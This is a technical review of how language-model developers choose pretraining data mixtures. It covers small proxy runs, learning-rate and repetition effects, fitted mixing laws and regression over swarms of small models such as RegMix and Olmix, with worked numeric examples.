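The correlation below 0.75 at standard settings roughly agrees with the 80% decision accuracy that Magnusson and colleagues reached with fixed settings, if both are taken as ordinary proxies at their best. Much of the apparent difference comes from the units. If the small and large models' scores follow a joint normal distribution, 80% decision accuracy corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.80, and correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. The tiny learning rate would therefore add perhaps ten percentage points of decision accuracy.

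Even that comparison is rough, because the two studies differ in three ways. First, Magnusson and colleagues used one set of settings at each size for the targets too, so a recipe that happened to suit those settings could do well at both scales. This would raise the agreement without helping a team that tunes its large model choose a better recipe. Second, the studies compared different recipes. Removing one small source from the Pile may hardly change the loss, while C4 and the Pile are easy to tell apart, so both results depend on the share of recipe pairs that are close. Third, Wang and colleagues ranked recipes mainly by loss on the Pile, while Magnusson and colleagues ranked them by accuracy on ten benchmarks, which is noisier. Measuring how much the learning rate contributes would require rerunning the 25 recipes with low-rate proxies and separately tuned targets.

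### Tokens, schedule and seeds

The other settings seem to matter less, at least when the learning rate is tiny. Wang and colleagues varied the proxies' batch size from 32 to 256 and their weight decay from 0.001 to 1, and the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. When they varied the training length from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, it stayed above 0.85, but they tested this on only 14 recipes and a 410-million-parameter target. They trained the proxies in full 32-bit precision because very small updates can otherwise be lost to rounding.

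*Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) shows that the best learning rate changes with the length of the run, so at ordinary learning rates, a developer who changes the number of tokens per parameter in the proxies also needs to choose a new rate. The developer also can't find the target's rate by simply extending the trend from the small runs, because *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best rate at large scale is higher than a straight line through those runs, on logarithmic axes, would predict.

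The learning rate schedule matters most when the recipe specifies an order for the data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports experiments on a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. In one set of runs, the model trained on another 21 billion tokens, a tenth of them mathematics. When the learning rate fell steadily through this second stage, mixing the mathematics with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but when the rate stayed constant, saving it for the end was better. Proxies for a recipe with several stages should therefore follow the learning rate schedule planned for the target.

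Training each recipe with extra seeds helps most when the recipes perform similarly. If two recipes' true scores differ by one standard deviation of the noise between seeds, averaging three runs of each instead of one raises the chance of picking the better recipe from 76% to 89%. Wang and colleagues found that rankings varied much less between seeds when the learning rate was tiny, so tiny learning rates reduce the need for extra seeds.

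### Matching the repetition of the large run

A short run normally repeats scarce data less often than the target run will. The developer can correct this by shrinking the pool of unique documents along with the run. Suppose the target trains on T tokens, a share h of them from a domain with n unique tokens. It passes over the domain Th/n times. If the proxy run and the pool are both S times smaller, the number of passes is

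(T/S)h / (n/S) = Th/n,

the same as before. In the earlier example of a 60-billion-token domain, the proxy run is 2,000 times shorter than the target run, so it should draw on only 30 million tokens of that domain. To build such a pool, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes shuffling the domain's sequences once, keeping the first ones up to the limit, and reshuffling them between passes. It also finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data. A proxy without this design may therefore underestimate the harm to a target that has it.

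*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on mixtures of FineWeb and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. Mixtures were judged by loss on other WikiText articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a target run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText, or about five passes over WikiText. In runs one-sixteenth as long that used the full WikiText pool, the best mixture contained no FineWeb. Training on WikiText alone takes only about two passes over the pool in these short runs, but would take 32 in the target run. When the WikiText pool was also cut to one-sixteenth of its size, runs of the same short length gave a best FineWeb share within 10 percentage points of the target run's.

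Each of these short runs uses about 6% of the target's tokens, but Zhou and colleagues had to train one for every mixture they tried, in steps of five percentage points. The proxies were the same size as the target and differed only in training length, so the experiment doesn't show that one could find the right mixture with a much smaller model. That might not work, since the best number of passes in the full-length runs was about 24 for a 30-million-parameter model. At that size, the correction raised the forecast error from 0.25 to 0.55, probably because the shrunken pool had too little text to learn from.

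Tiny learning rates may also conflict with this correction. Repetition does harm only after a model has learned its training text fairly well, which is unlikely when a proxy's parameters barely move. A heavily repeated corpus could then rank first even if the pool is the right size. Wang and colleagues leave training with repeated data to future work, so for recipes that depend on scarce sources, a normal learning rate tuned separately for each recipe is safer for now.

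## Fitting a formula that predicts loss from the mixture

Comparing finished runs ranks only the mixtures a team has tried, which probably don't include the best one. A mixing law lets the team estimate the loss for untried mixtures. The team trains small models on a few dozen mixtures, fits the law to their losses, and looks for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, published one of the earliest of these formulas. They began with two domains of the Pile, GitHub code and web pages, and trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of them. After subtracting a constant from the losses on code, they found that the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the share of code rose. The same held for web pages. For M domains with shares h₁, …, h_M, they extended this exponential curve to

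L_i = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij h_j).

- L_i is the validation loss on domain i, at a fixed model size and number of training tokens.
- c_i is the part of that loss that no change of mixture can remove.
- k_i scales the part that does depend on the mixture.
- t_ij describes how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i.

Because the shares always sum to one, the data determine only the differences between the t_ij values for a given i. Adding 1 to all of them multiplies the exponential by e, and dividing k_i by e cancels the change. If t_ij is lower than t_il, moving some of the mixture from domain l to domain j reduces the loss on domain i. Ye and colleagues read a negative t_ij as a sign that domain j helps with domain i, and a positive one as a sign that it hurts, but this reading needs some care because the data don't determine the signs.

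When the law was fitted to five broad domains of the Pile, the loss on most domains depended mainly on their own share of the mixture. But training on dialogue also lowered the loss on internet text, and training on code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

Training on one domain can hurt performance on another even if their contents don't conflict. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) theorize that all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has many rare skills of its own. In their theory, a model can learn only a limited number of skills and learns the ones that reduce its training loss most. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills reduce that loss more, so the model learns more of them and fewer rare skills from other domains.

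### A worked example with two domains

Suppose a corpus contains only web text and code, and h is the share of code. The share of web text is 1 − h, so the law for the loss on code reduces to

L = c + k·exp(th),

where t is the difference between the two original coefficients. There are three unknowns, so three runs are enough. In this invented case, small models trained with 0%, 25% and 50% code have losses of 3.000, 2.687 and 2.472.

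The loss drops by 0.313 and then by 0.215. On an exponential curve, equal steps in h multiply the drop by the same factor, here exp(0.25t). That factor is 0.215/0.313 = 0.687, so t = ln(0.687)/0.25, or about −1.5. The first drop equals k(1 − 0.687), so k is about 1, and c is 3.000 − 1 = 2. At 75% code, the law predicts a loss of 2 + exp(−1.125), or about 2.325.

Minimizing this loss alone would mean training only on code. If the developer also cares about web text, the best mixture depends on how much of each the validation set contains. Suppose the loss on web text is 2.6 + 0.2·exp(1.5h), which rises as code replaces web text. If the validation set is half code and half web text, the average loss is lowest at about 54% code. With the same curves and a validation set that is 80% code, the best share of code is almost 100%.

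With more domains, the calculation is similar. The overall loss is a weighted sum of the domain losses, Σ_i s_i L_i, where s_i is the share of domain i in the validation set. If every k_i is positive, this sum is convex, so any local minimum a search finds is also the global minimum.

Developers don't always know the composition of their validation set, for instance if it consists of user queries. Ye and colleagues then treat the set as a blend of hidden domains and fit the weights s_i along with the formula's other parameters. In a test on the five broad Pile domains, this gave lower errors than adding up separately fitted domain losses, as long as they used at least five hidden domains. Using many more did no harm, and they usually used 30.

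### Choosing the form and the runs

Ye and colleagues compared four ways of combining the exponentials on mixtures of GitHub code, web pages and books. They fitted each to 24 mixtures and tested it on eight others. The form they chose had an average error of 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest loss gave errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

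A formula with a separate exponential for each training domain did about as well, but they preferred the one above because it has fewer coefficients. They also note that many functions would predict decently, because each domain's share lies between 0 and 1 and the task is mostly to fill in gaps between known points. The good fit shows that loss varies smoothly with the mixture, but it is weak evidence for this particular equation.

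For M domains, each L_i has M + 1 independent coefficients, so a fit needs at least that many runs. The total number of coefficients across all domains grows with the square of M. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grew much more slowly, probably because so many of the interactions are close to zero. But for each number of runs, they reported the set of mixtures that happened to give the lowest error, so a developer who picks mixtures in advance may need more runs.

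The choice of mixtures matters because runs clustered in one region give little information about the others. Ye and colleagues built candidate mixtures by starting each domain at the largest share its supply allowed and repeatedly halving it, which spreads the losses fairly evenly. They trained 70-million-parameter models on 40 of these candidates, chose the group of 20 that best predicted the losses of all 40, and trained the larger proxy models on only those 20.

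### Extrapolating before fitting the mixture

The law holds for one model size and one training length, and rank invariance is only approximate. When Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures with models of several sizes, at most ten of them kept the same relative order at every size. They therefore forecast each mixture's loss at target scale and fit the law to the forecasts:

1. For each mixture and each small model size, fit loss as a function of training steps S, L(S) = E₁ + B/S^β, and extend the curve to the target's number of steps.
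2. For each mixture, fit these forecasts as a function of model size N, L(N) = E₂ + A/N^α, and extend the curve to the target's size.
3. Fit the mixing law to the resulting losses, one per mixture, and search for the best mixture.

They fit steps and size separately because fitting the full formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in one go proved unstable.

Each stage uses the previous stage's forecasts as if they were measurements, so their errors carry over. In a check on three mixtures, extending the loss curves of 70-million-parameter models from 30,000 to 100,000 steps gave an average error of 0.02. Extrapolating from models of up to 305 million parameters to one of 410 million gave an error of only 0.003, but that is a small increase in size.

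Such errors matter less when they are the same for every mixture. If every forecast in the two-domain example were too low by 0.02, c would fall by 0.02 and the predicted best mixture would stay the same. If only the forecast at 50% code were too low by 0.02, the fitted t would change from −1.5 to about −1.15, and the predicted loss at 75% code would be too low by about 0.05, more than twice the original error. Ye and colleagues found that their final predictions were below the true losses, which they attribute to the step and size curves, but the predicted order of the mixtures they checked was correct.

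Chen, Miao and colleagues think this build-up of errors fundamentally limits how far the nested method can transfer across scales. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) also argue that existing mixture laws extrapolate poorly to large models, and they include model size in their formula.

### The test at 1 billion parameters

Ye and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The training data came from RedPajama, a corpus with seven domains, and the validation data came from the Pile. The proxies had 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters and were each trained on 30 billion tokens, using the first part of the learning rate schedule planned for the target.

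The model trained on the optimized mixture matched the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture after 73% of the steps. Extrapolating the step curve suggests that the default mixture would need about 48% more training to match the optimized mixture's final loss. The optimized mixture also gave a lower loss than mixtures from DoReMi and DoGE, two earlier methods that adjust the shares while a proxy model trains.

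Common Crawl web pages fell from 67% of the default mixture to 12.5% of the new one, while ArXiv papers rose from 2.5% to 25% and GitHub code from 4.5% to 14%. Much of this shift probably reflects the validation set, the Pile, which is rich in academic papers and code. A different validation set would probably lead to a different mixture, and perhaps a smaller gain.

The mixture also depends on the length of the run. In a run of 100 billion tokens, giving ArXiv papers a 25% share takes 25 billion tokens, and SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, has only about 29 billion. Because Ye and colleagues capped the shares so that no domain ran out, they never fitted the law to repeated data. We therefore can't tell from it whether 25% would still be a good share in a run of several trillion tokens.

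By the 6ND rule, the proxy runs for 20 mixtures used about five times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter run they were meant to guide. The procedure saves compute only when the target run is much larger. If the step and size curves remain accurate over a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, as Ye and colleagues expect, the proxy runs would use between a fiftieth and a fifth as much compute as the target run.

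### Finding a safe share for continued training

The law has a simpler use when a developer wants to add a skill to an existing model. Training the model further on new data can make it worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in some of the original data reduces the damage, and the two-domain law can estimate how much is needed. If L₀ is the loss on the original data before the extra training, the largest safe share of new data is

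h* = ln((L₀ − c)/k)/t,

where c, k and t come from fitting the loss on the original data. In the invented example, the curve for web text was 2.6 + 0.2·exp(1.5h). With an L₀ of 2.9, the model could take up to about 27% code without getting worse at web text.

Ye and colleagues tried this with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly trained on the Pile. They trained it on another 10 billion tokens of Pile text and Python code in four mixtures, fitted the curve and solved for the critical share. A model trained at that share kept about the same loss on the Pile and improved on Python. This is easier than choosing a pretraining mixture, since there is only one share to set and no extrapolation to a larger model.

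### A power law in each domain's own share

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, drop the interactions between domains and use a power law:

L_i = (A_i/h_i^α_i) · (B_i/s^β_i + C_i),

where s is the number of training steps. The loss on a domain depends only on its own share and on the length of training. For the 22 domains of the Pile, this takes 110 coefficients, compared with 528 for the exponential law at a single training length. Ge and colleagues suggest that as few as two mixtures could be enough for a fit.

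Under the power law, each doubling of a domain's share reduces its loss by the same percentage, so going from 1% to 2% helps as much as going from 20% to 40%. Under the exponential law, the benefit depends on the number of percentage points added. The power law also gives an infinite loss at a share of zero. Ye and colleagues rejected it for this reason, since a model that has seen no code can still predict code to some extent from what it learned elsewhere.

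Ge and colleagues report average errors below 0.2% when predicting the loss of 280-million-parameter models at the end of training, but this was a fairly easy test. They measured the loss every 5 billion tokens and held out only the last measurement, so they were predicting the loss at about 100 billion tokens from a curve that already extended to 95 billion. In a harder test, they fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted the losses for two others. The average R² was at least 0.97, though it was only 0.79 for the worst-predicted domain of the Pile.

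They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama. Their mixture matched the default's loss in 80,000 steps, while the mixture from Ye and colleagues took 160,000. This is weak evidence about the formulas if, as seems likely, Ye and colleagues had optimized that mixture for the Pile.

Dai and Zheng provide a more direct comparison. They took 64 existing models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 Pile domains, fitted several laws to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others. Their own formula, based on the theory of limited capacity, came out ahead:

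| Law | Coefficients | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, Ye and colleagues | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| Power law, Ge and colleagues | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| Limited capacity, Dai and Zheng | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |

Of the two older laws, the exponential law has more than twice the relative error of the power law but less than half its absolute error. It may do badly on a few domains with very low loss, where a small error is a large percentage. Dai and Zheng also fitted its 19 coefficients per domain from fewer than 64 runs, with a simpler fitting routine than they used for their own law. I would conclude from this table only that estimating interactions between domains takes many runs, not that the interactions are unimportant.

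### Good formulas with bad coefficients

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Aioli* why methods for choosing mixtures so often fail to beat the trivial baseline of giving every domain the same share. They showed that several seemingly unrelated methods amount to minimizing the average loss under some mixing law. The method of Ye and colleagues uses the exponential law, fitted once before the main run. DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It adjust the mixture during training, and their update rules are equivalent to a linear law for how the next stretch of training will change each loss.

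Both the exponential and the linear law fitted well on 160-million-parameter models trained on two, three or seven domains of SlimPajama, with average R² values of 0.991 and 0.947 respectively. DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It calculate the coefficients by their own rules instead of fitting them to observed losses, and the results were often far from the best-fitting values. DoReMi's rule, for example, sets all interactions between different domains to zero. Methods whose coefficients were closer to the fitted ones tended to improve more on a mixture with equal shares of each domain, though this closeness explained only about half of the variation in improvement.

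This criticism doesn't apply to Ye and colleagues' law, because its coefficients do come from a fit. Fitted to ten full-length runs, the law beat equal shares in only four of six settings. It did worst with all seven domains, where its perplexity was 28.1, against 26.4 for equal shares. Ten runs is barely more than the minimum of eight needed for seven domains, and Chen, Hu and colleagues expect a larger budget to help.

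When they limited the combined length of the fitting runs to half that of one full run, the perplexity from the law's mixture rose to 37.7 on the seven domains. Evidently, a mixture that is best early in training can be a very poor choice for a longer run. But they used the mixture from the short runs without first extrapolating the losses to the full length, so this tests only the formula, not the nested procedure.

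Their own method, Aioli, estimates the linear law's coefficients during the main run. It trains on lopsided mixtures for part of each stage, records how each domain's loss responds, and updates the shares accordingly. Without any extra runs, it beat equal shares in all six settings, by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity. However, the experiments were very small, with the longest runs using about 0.66 billion tokens, or four per parameter. They also scored every domain equally, which makes equal shares an unusually strong baseline.

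### Outside the fitted runs

These laws predict loss, mostly on the domains that the models trained on. Dai and Zheng leave downstream tasks and unseen domains to future work. A developer can instead regress benchmark scores on the mixture, but either kind of formula lacks coefficients for a new data source until the developer has trained some models on that source.

Even when the domains are familiar, large parts of the mixture space may contain no proxy runs. If no proxy had more than 30% code, a prediction for 60% is an extrapolation, even though 60% is an ordinary share. Ge and colleagues used shares from 0.07% to 73% in their experiments, and they don't guarantee that their law holds outside that range.

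Searching for the optimum makes this worse because picking the mixture with the lowest predicted loss favors mixtures whose loss the formula underestimates. As a precaution, the developer can train one more small model on the proposed mixture and compare its loss with the prediction for that model size. If the two losses differ by more than the usual error, the developer can add the run to the fit and search again.

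That check would miss a sudden change that occurs only in larger models. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount a model learns from a small, fact-rich source can jump at a critical mixing ratio or model size. A smooth curve fitted to runs below the jump has no term that could produce that jump.

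## Searching for a mixture with regression over many small runs

A developer who wants a good mixture doesn't necessarily need an accurate law for the loss. A function that puts mixtures in the right order is enough, and it can predict benchmark scores directly. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Train a swarm of K small models, each on a different mixture, and score them all on the same tasks.
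2. Fit a regression f̂(p) that predicts the score from the mixture weights p.
3. Search for the p with the best predicted score and train the large model on it.

The method of Ye and colleagues fits this pattern, but it extrapolates to the target scale before fitting the regression. Many later methods skip the extrapolation and rely on rank invariance. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the chosen mixture must then transfer twice, from mixtures in the swarm to mixtures outside it, and from proxy scale to target scale. More runs and a better regression help with the first transfer but do little for the second.

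### From one proxy to 512

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, uses two small models instead of a swarm. The first, the reference model, trains on an unoptimized mixture. The second is the proxy, and its mixture changes as it trains. The method keeps comparing the two models' losses on each domain and gives more weight to domains where the proxy is furthest behind. In symbols, it looks for

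min over θ, max over p of Σ_i p_i (L_i(θ) − L_i,ref),

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters and L_i,ref is the reference model's loss on domain i. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.0 on web text and 1.5 on code, while the reference model has 2.9 and 1.2. Code gets the extra weight, although its loss is lower. At the end, DoReMi averages the weights over the whole run and uses the average as a fixed mixture for the large model.

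*CausalMix* (2026) notes that DoReMi has no access to downstream tasks. DoReMi tries to keep the model from falling behind on any domain, including those the developer cares little about. A single run with changing domain weights also gives little information about any one fixed mixture, because the loss at each step depends on all the data the proxy has already trained on.

In *RegMix*, first released in 2024, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained 512 models, each on a fixed mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. Each model had 1 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens. These runs can all happen at the same time, unlike the stages of one long run. They scored mixtures by the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's web pages. Predicting this loss for a million simulated mixtures takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary CPU, and they averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss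 to get the final mixture.

To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each on 25 billion tokens of a different mixture. The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. By their estimate, the swarm used about 2% of the compute needed to train one such model. The method matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of DoReMi's compute. They also found that, for the same compute, many short runs were better than fewer long ones, with 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each giving a better ranking than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

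### How small the proxies can be

Chen, Murray and colleagues developed Olmix while choosing the data for Olmo 3, and they tested the choices in the three steps one at a time. In most of these tests they divided DCLM into 24 topics and trained 1-billion-parameter targets on 100 billion tokens. They scored models by their average bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering.

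Proxies with 30 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens, had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the targets, compared with 0.73 for the 1-million-parameter proxies. By the same conversion as before, the larger proxies ranked about 86% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 77% for the smaller ones.

The 0.73 seems to contradict the 0.97 that Liu and colleagues got from "1M" models. But Chen, Murray and colleagues inspected the public RegMix code and found that those models had closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their own test. Much of that difference in size may arise because Liu and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 256 numbers per row, that table has 12.8 million parameters.

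The effect is even larger in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Its "70M" model has only 2.6 million parameters outside the embeddings, because the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. A recommended proxy size is therefore of little use unless the reader knows whether it includes embedding parameters.

The right proxy size also depends on the score used to rank the mixtures. Belenki and colleagues trained models of several sizes, up to 510 million parameters, on the same 55 mixtures. Their 70M proxies predicted the ranking by loss on Common Crawl web pages almost as well as their 280M proxies. The 70M proxies were substantially worse when they had to order each pair of mixtures correctly on three averages at once: the loss on the training domains, the loss on benchmark questions, and the loss on both together. The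 RegMix test used a single loss on web pages, so it was an easier test.

By contrast, proxy size made little difference in *RegMix-D* (2026), an extension of RegMix that changes the mixture during training. Increasing the proxies from 1 million to 120 million parameters changed the target model's average score over 13 tasks by at most 0.05 points. *RegMix-D* may use RegMix's way of counting parameters, and several mixtures near the best one may give about equally good models. On this evidence, 15 to 30 million parameters is a reasonable minimum for a proxy, and a score that combines very different abilities needs larger proxies.

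### How many runs

Olmix uses the exponential law of Ye and colleagues but applies it to a benchmark task instead of a validation domain, so fitting it for m domains still takes at least m + 1 runs. Chen, Murray and colleagues tried one to five times that minimum on sets of 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. They measured how much worse each proposed mixture was than the best one they found for the same set.

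The error depended on the multiple and hardly at all on the number of domains. From three times the minimum upward it was close to zero, so they recommend

K ≥ 3(m + 1).

The number of runs therefore grows linearly with the number of domains, whereas some earlier work assumed it grows quadratically. A likely reason is that each run yields a score on every task, so adding tasks adds coefficients but doesn't require more runs.

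For 24 domains, the rule gives 75 runs. At 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, each run takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and all 75 take about 4 × 10¹⁹. Training one of the 1-billion-parameter target models in these tests on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the 75 small runs together use about 7% as much compute.

The swarm uses only about 0.004% of the compute used in the main training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Even 75 proxies with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, would use less than 5%. A team that chose its mixture only once could use proxies with far more than 30 million parameters, but in practice teams choose it many times.

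### When the set of domains changes

Developers keep adding, removing, splitting and rewriting datasets, and each change makes the old mixture out of date. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore keep the old proportions among the unaffected domains and treat those domains as one. If a team adds 4 domains to an existing 60, the new search has 5 weights to set instead of 64, and the rule requires 18 runs instead of 195.

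Reuse was tested on a sequence of five updates that ended with 64 domains. It needed 74% fewer runs than starting again after each update and kept 95% of the improvement over the natural mixture, in which each domain's share is proportional to its size. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model was 11.6% better than one trained on the natural mixture.

Reuse works less well when old and new domains affect the same tasks. For instance, a new code dataset may make an older one less valuable, but freezing the old proportions prevents the search from reducing the older dataset relative to web text. To fix this, the search can also adjust the proportions of a few old domains. In the same test, this kept 98% of the improvement and used 67% fewer runs.

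### Where to place the runs

Teams usually draw the swarm's mixtures at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of shares that sum to one. The developer chooses the distribution's center and its concentration. Lower concentrations spread the draws farther from the center, and low enough values produce very lopsided mixtures. Liu and colleagues centered their distribution on the natural mixture and varied the concentration from 0.1 to 5. For a domain with a natural share of 10%, the standard deviation of the share is 29 percentage points at a concentration of 0.1 and 12 points at 5.

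A swarm can be dense, with every domain in every run, or sparse, with some domains left out of some runs. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that sparse swarms led to better mixtures of the 24 web topics, while dense swarms were better for mixing whole sources such as code and academic papers. They suggest that some topics, such as adult content, are best left out, and a regression can only learn this if some runs omit them. Sources have usually already been selected, so the best mixture probably uses all of them.

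The center matters too. A swarm centered on a mixture that the team had reason to think good did about as well as one centered on the natural mixture, while a badly placed center cost more than any other change in this table. Lower scores are better:

| Change to the default Olmix settings | Average bits per byte at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.765 |
| Swarm centered on a promising mixture | 0.763 |
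| Swarm centered on a poor mixture | 0.797 |
| One regression for each family of tasks | 0.777 |
| One regression for the overall average | 0.774 |
| Repetition cap on the swarm, none on the search | 0.775 |
| Repetition cap on both | 0.786 |

Differences of a few thousandths probably don't mean much. The regressions for task families predicted held-out mixtures better than the single regression did, but they led to a slightly worse large model. Chen, Murray and colleagues attribute the worse result to noise.

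### Which regression, and which score

Published methods use different regressions, and each paper reports a good fit for its own choice. Liu and colleagues preferred LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree divides the mixtures into boxes ("more than 20% code, less than 5% patents") and predicts one value per box. Trees can represent almost any pattern, but they need enough runs to fill the boxes. Some other methods use a power law, and others use a Gaussian process, which predicts similar scores for similar mixtures and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

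Chen, Murray and colleagues compared these choices and found that the best one depends on the number of runs in the swarm. With 25 runs for 24 domains, the minimum, an adaptation of Ge and colleagues' power law predicted best. With 75 or more runs, the exponential law predicted best. LightGBM still did not fit well with 118 runs.

This explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues had 512 runs for 17 domains, 28 times the minimum, and LightGBM ranked their 1-billion-parameter models better than linear regression did (a correlation of 0.97 against 0.88). The exponential law is the better choice for a team with three times the minimum number of runs.

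Olmix also fits a separate regression for each of the 52 tasks and averages the predictions. More code in the mixture may help with programming and hurt commonsense questions, and a single regression on the average score would have to fit both effects with one set of coefficients. The separate fits gave the best predictions and the best large model, although the greater noise of single tasks could have made them less accurate.

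Optimizing the mixture for the wrong score can make the model worse at downstream tasks. Belenki and colleagues optimized the mixture of SlimPajama's seven domains for three different scores and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture. Minimizing the average loss on the seven training domains reduced that loss, but the model averaged 35.2% on ten downstream tasks, below the 37.0% of the natural mixture. Minimizing the loss on questions and answers from four other benchmarks gave 38.2%, and minimizing both kinds of loss gave 38.3%. Across their 510-million-parameter models, the loss on the training domains had a rank correlation of 0.28 with downstream accuracy, compared with 0.84 for the loss on benchmark questions.

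### Keeping the search within bounds

Without limits, the search may propose a mixture that the developer doesn't have the data for. If domain j has N_j tokens, the run uses R tokens and the developer allows at most k passes, the search needs the constraint

p_j ≤ kN_j/R.

Olmix allows at most four passes over each domain's data (k = 4), so a domain with 60 billion tokens can supply at most 4% of a 6-trillion-token run. This cap may be too strict for small, valuable sources, since Sedova and colleagues found that a model can reuse scarce data 15 to 20 times when that data is part of a mixture.

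The cap on repeating data should apply to the search, not to the swarm of proxy runs, because short runs with a large share of a scarce domain help the regression learn that domain's effect. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the large model got worse when they capped the swarm as well as the search. When they capped only the swarm, the search proposed a mixture that used one domain's data five times.

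Loosening the cap by raising k from 2 to infinity also increased the share of software development text and reduced the share of literature. Under a tight cap, literature had mostly filled the part of the mixture that the cap kept software text from filling.

As with a mixing law, the search favors mixtures whose quality the regression overestimates. Suppose 1,000 mixtures are equally good, and the regression's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005 bits per byte. The best predicted score will be too optimistic by about 0.016 bits per byte on average. Real errors are similar for neighboring mixtures, so the effect is weaker in practice.

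Olmix counters this with a penalty for moving away from the natural mixture q. Instead of f̂(p) alone, the search minimizes

f̂(p) + λ Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i).

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. If a domain has a natural share of 5% and λ = 0.05, raising its share to 10% while scaling the other domains down in proportion adds a penalty of 0.001 bits per byte. Raising it to 40% adds 0.028, so a change that large needs a much larger predicted benefit to be worthwhile.

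Chen, Murray and colleagues compared searches with and without the penalty. The exact search without a penalty necessarily had the best predicted score, and λ = 0.05 had a worse predicted score than λ = 0.01. But among the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the proposed mixtures, the best came from λ = 0.05. This is over-optimization, in which, past some point, mixtures with better predicted scores produce worse models.

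The comparison doesn't show whether the regression or the change of scale was at fault, because it compares predictions for 30-million-parameter models with results from 1-billion-parameter models. A developer could find out by training a 30-million-parameter model on each proposed mixture. If the unpenalized mixture falls short of its prediction at that size, the regression is at fault, and more runs should help. If it keeps its lead at 30 million parameters but loses it at 1 billion, more runs of the same size won't help.

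Averaging the top 100 mixtures, as Liu and colleagues did, is a simpler precaution because errors that favor different mixtures partly cancel. But if two very different mixtures both score well, their average may be worse than either.

### Marin's 200 buckets

The Marin project has applied the method to far more domains. The team sorted text from 152 open datasets into 40 topics and divided each topic into five quality bands, which produced 200 buckets (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). They then trained just over 1,000 small models and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the bucket weights.

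The minimum was 201 runs. Marin used about five times that number, while the Olmix rule is to use three times, or 603 runs. The extra margin seems sensible because Chen, Murray and colleagues derived the rule from sets of at most 24 domains. Some of the 200 effects are probably easier to estimate than unrelated effects would be, because neighboring quality bands of one topic should behave alike.

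Dividing each topic into quality bands also lets developers use the regression to choose how strictly to filter. A weight of zero on the lowest band removes it, as a filter would, and the threshold can differ between topics. A developer who filters before mixing has to set one threshold, or guess at several, before seeing how filtering affects the mixture.

Held connects the swarm with Marin's most recent large run, probably the 535-billion-parameter model that the team began training in August 2026. In early September, Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reported that the run was matching the team's predictions. The run ended on November 5 after 18 trillion tokens, and Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, notes an update to the mixture and a second mixture phase during training. An accurate loss forecast for one mixture doesn't show that another would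 have been worse, so we can't judge how well the swarm worked for choosing a mixture without a second model of that size trained on a different one.

### Getting more from fewer runs

Belenki and colleagues reduce the number of runs by giving the regression better inputs. They train one model, called a data expert, on each domain alone. To estimate the loss for a mixture, they average the experts' predictions for each token, weighted by the mixture:

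P(token) = Σ_i p_i P_i(token).

Suppose the code expert gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and the web expert gives it 0.1. At 25% code, the weighted average is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. At 75% code, the weighted average is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. Once the experts' probabilities are saved, estimating the loss for a new mixture requires only this arithmetic and no further training.

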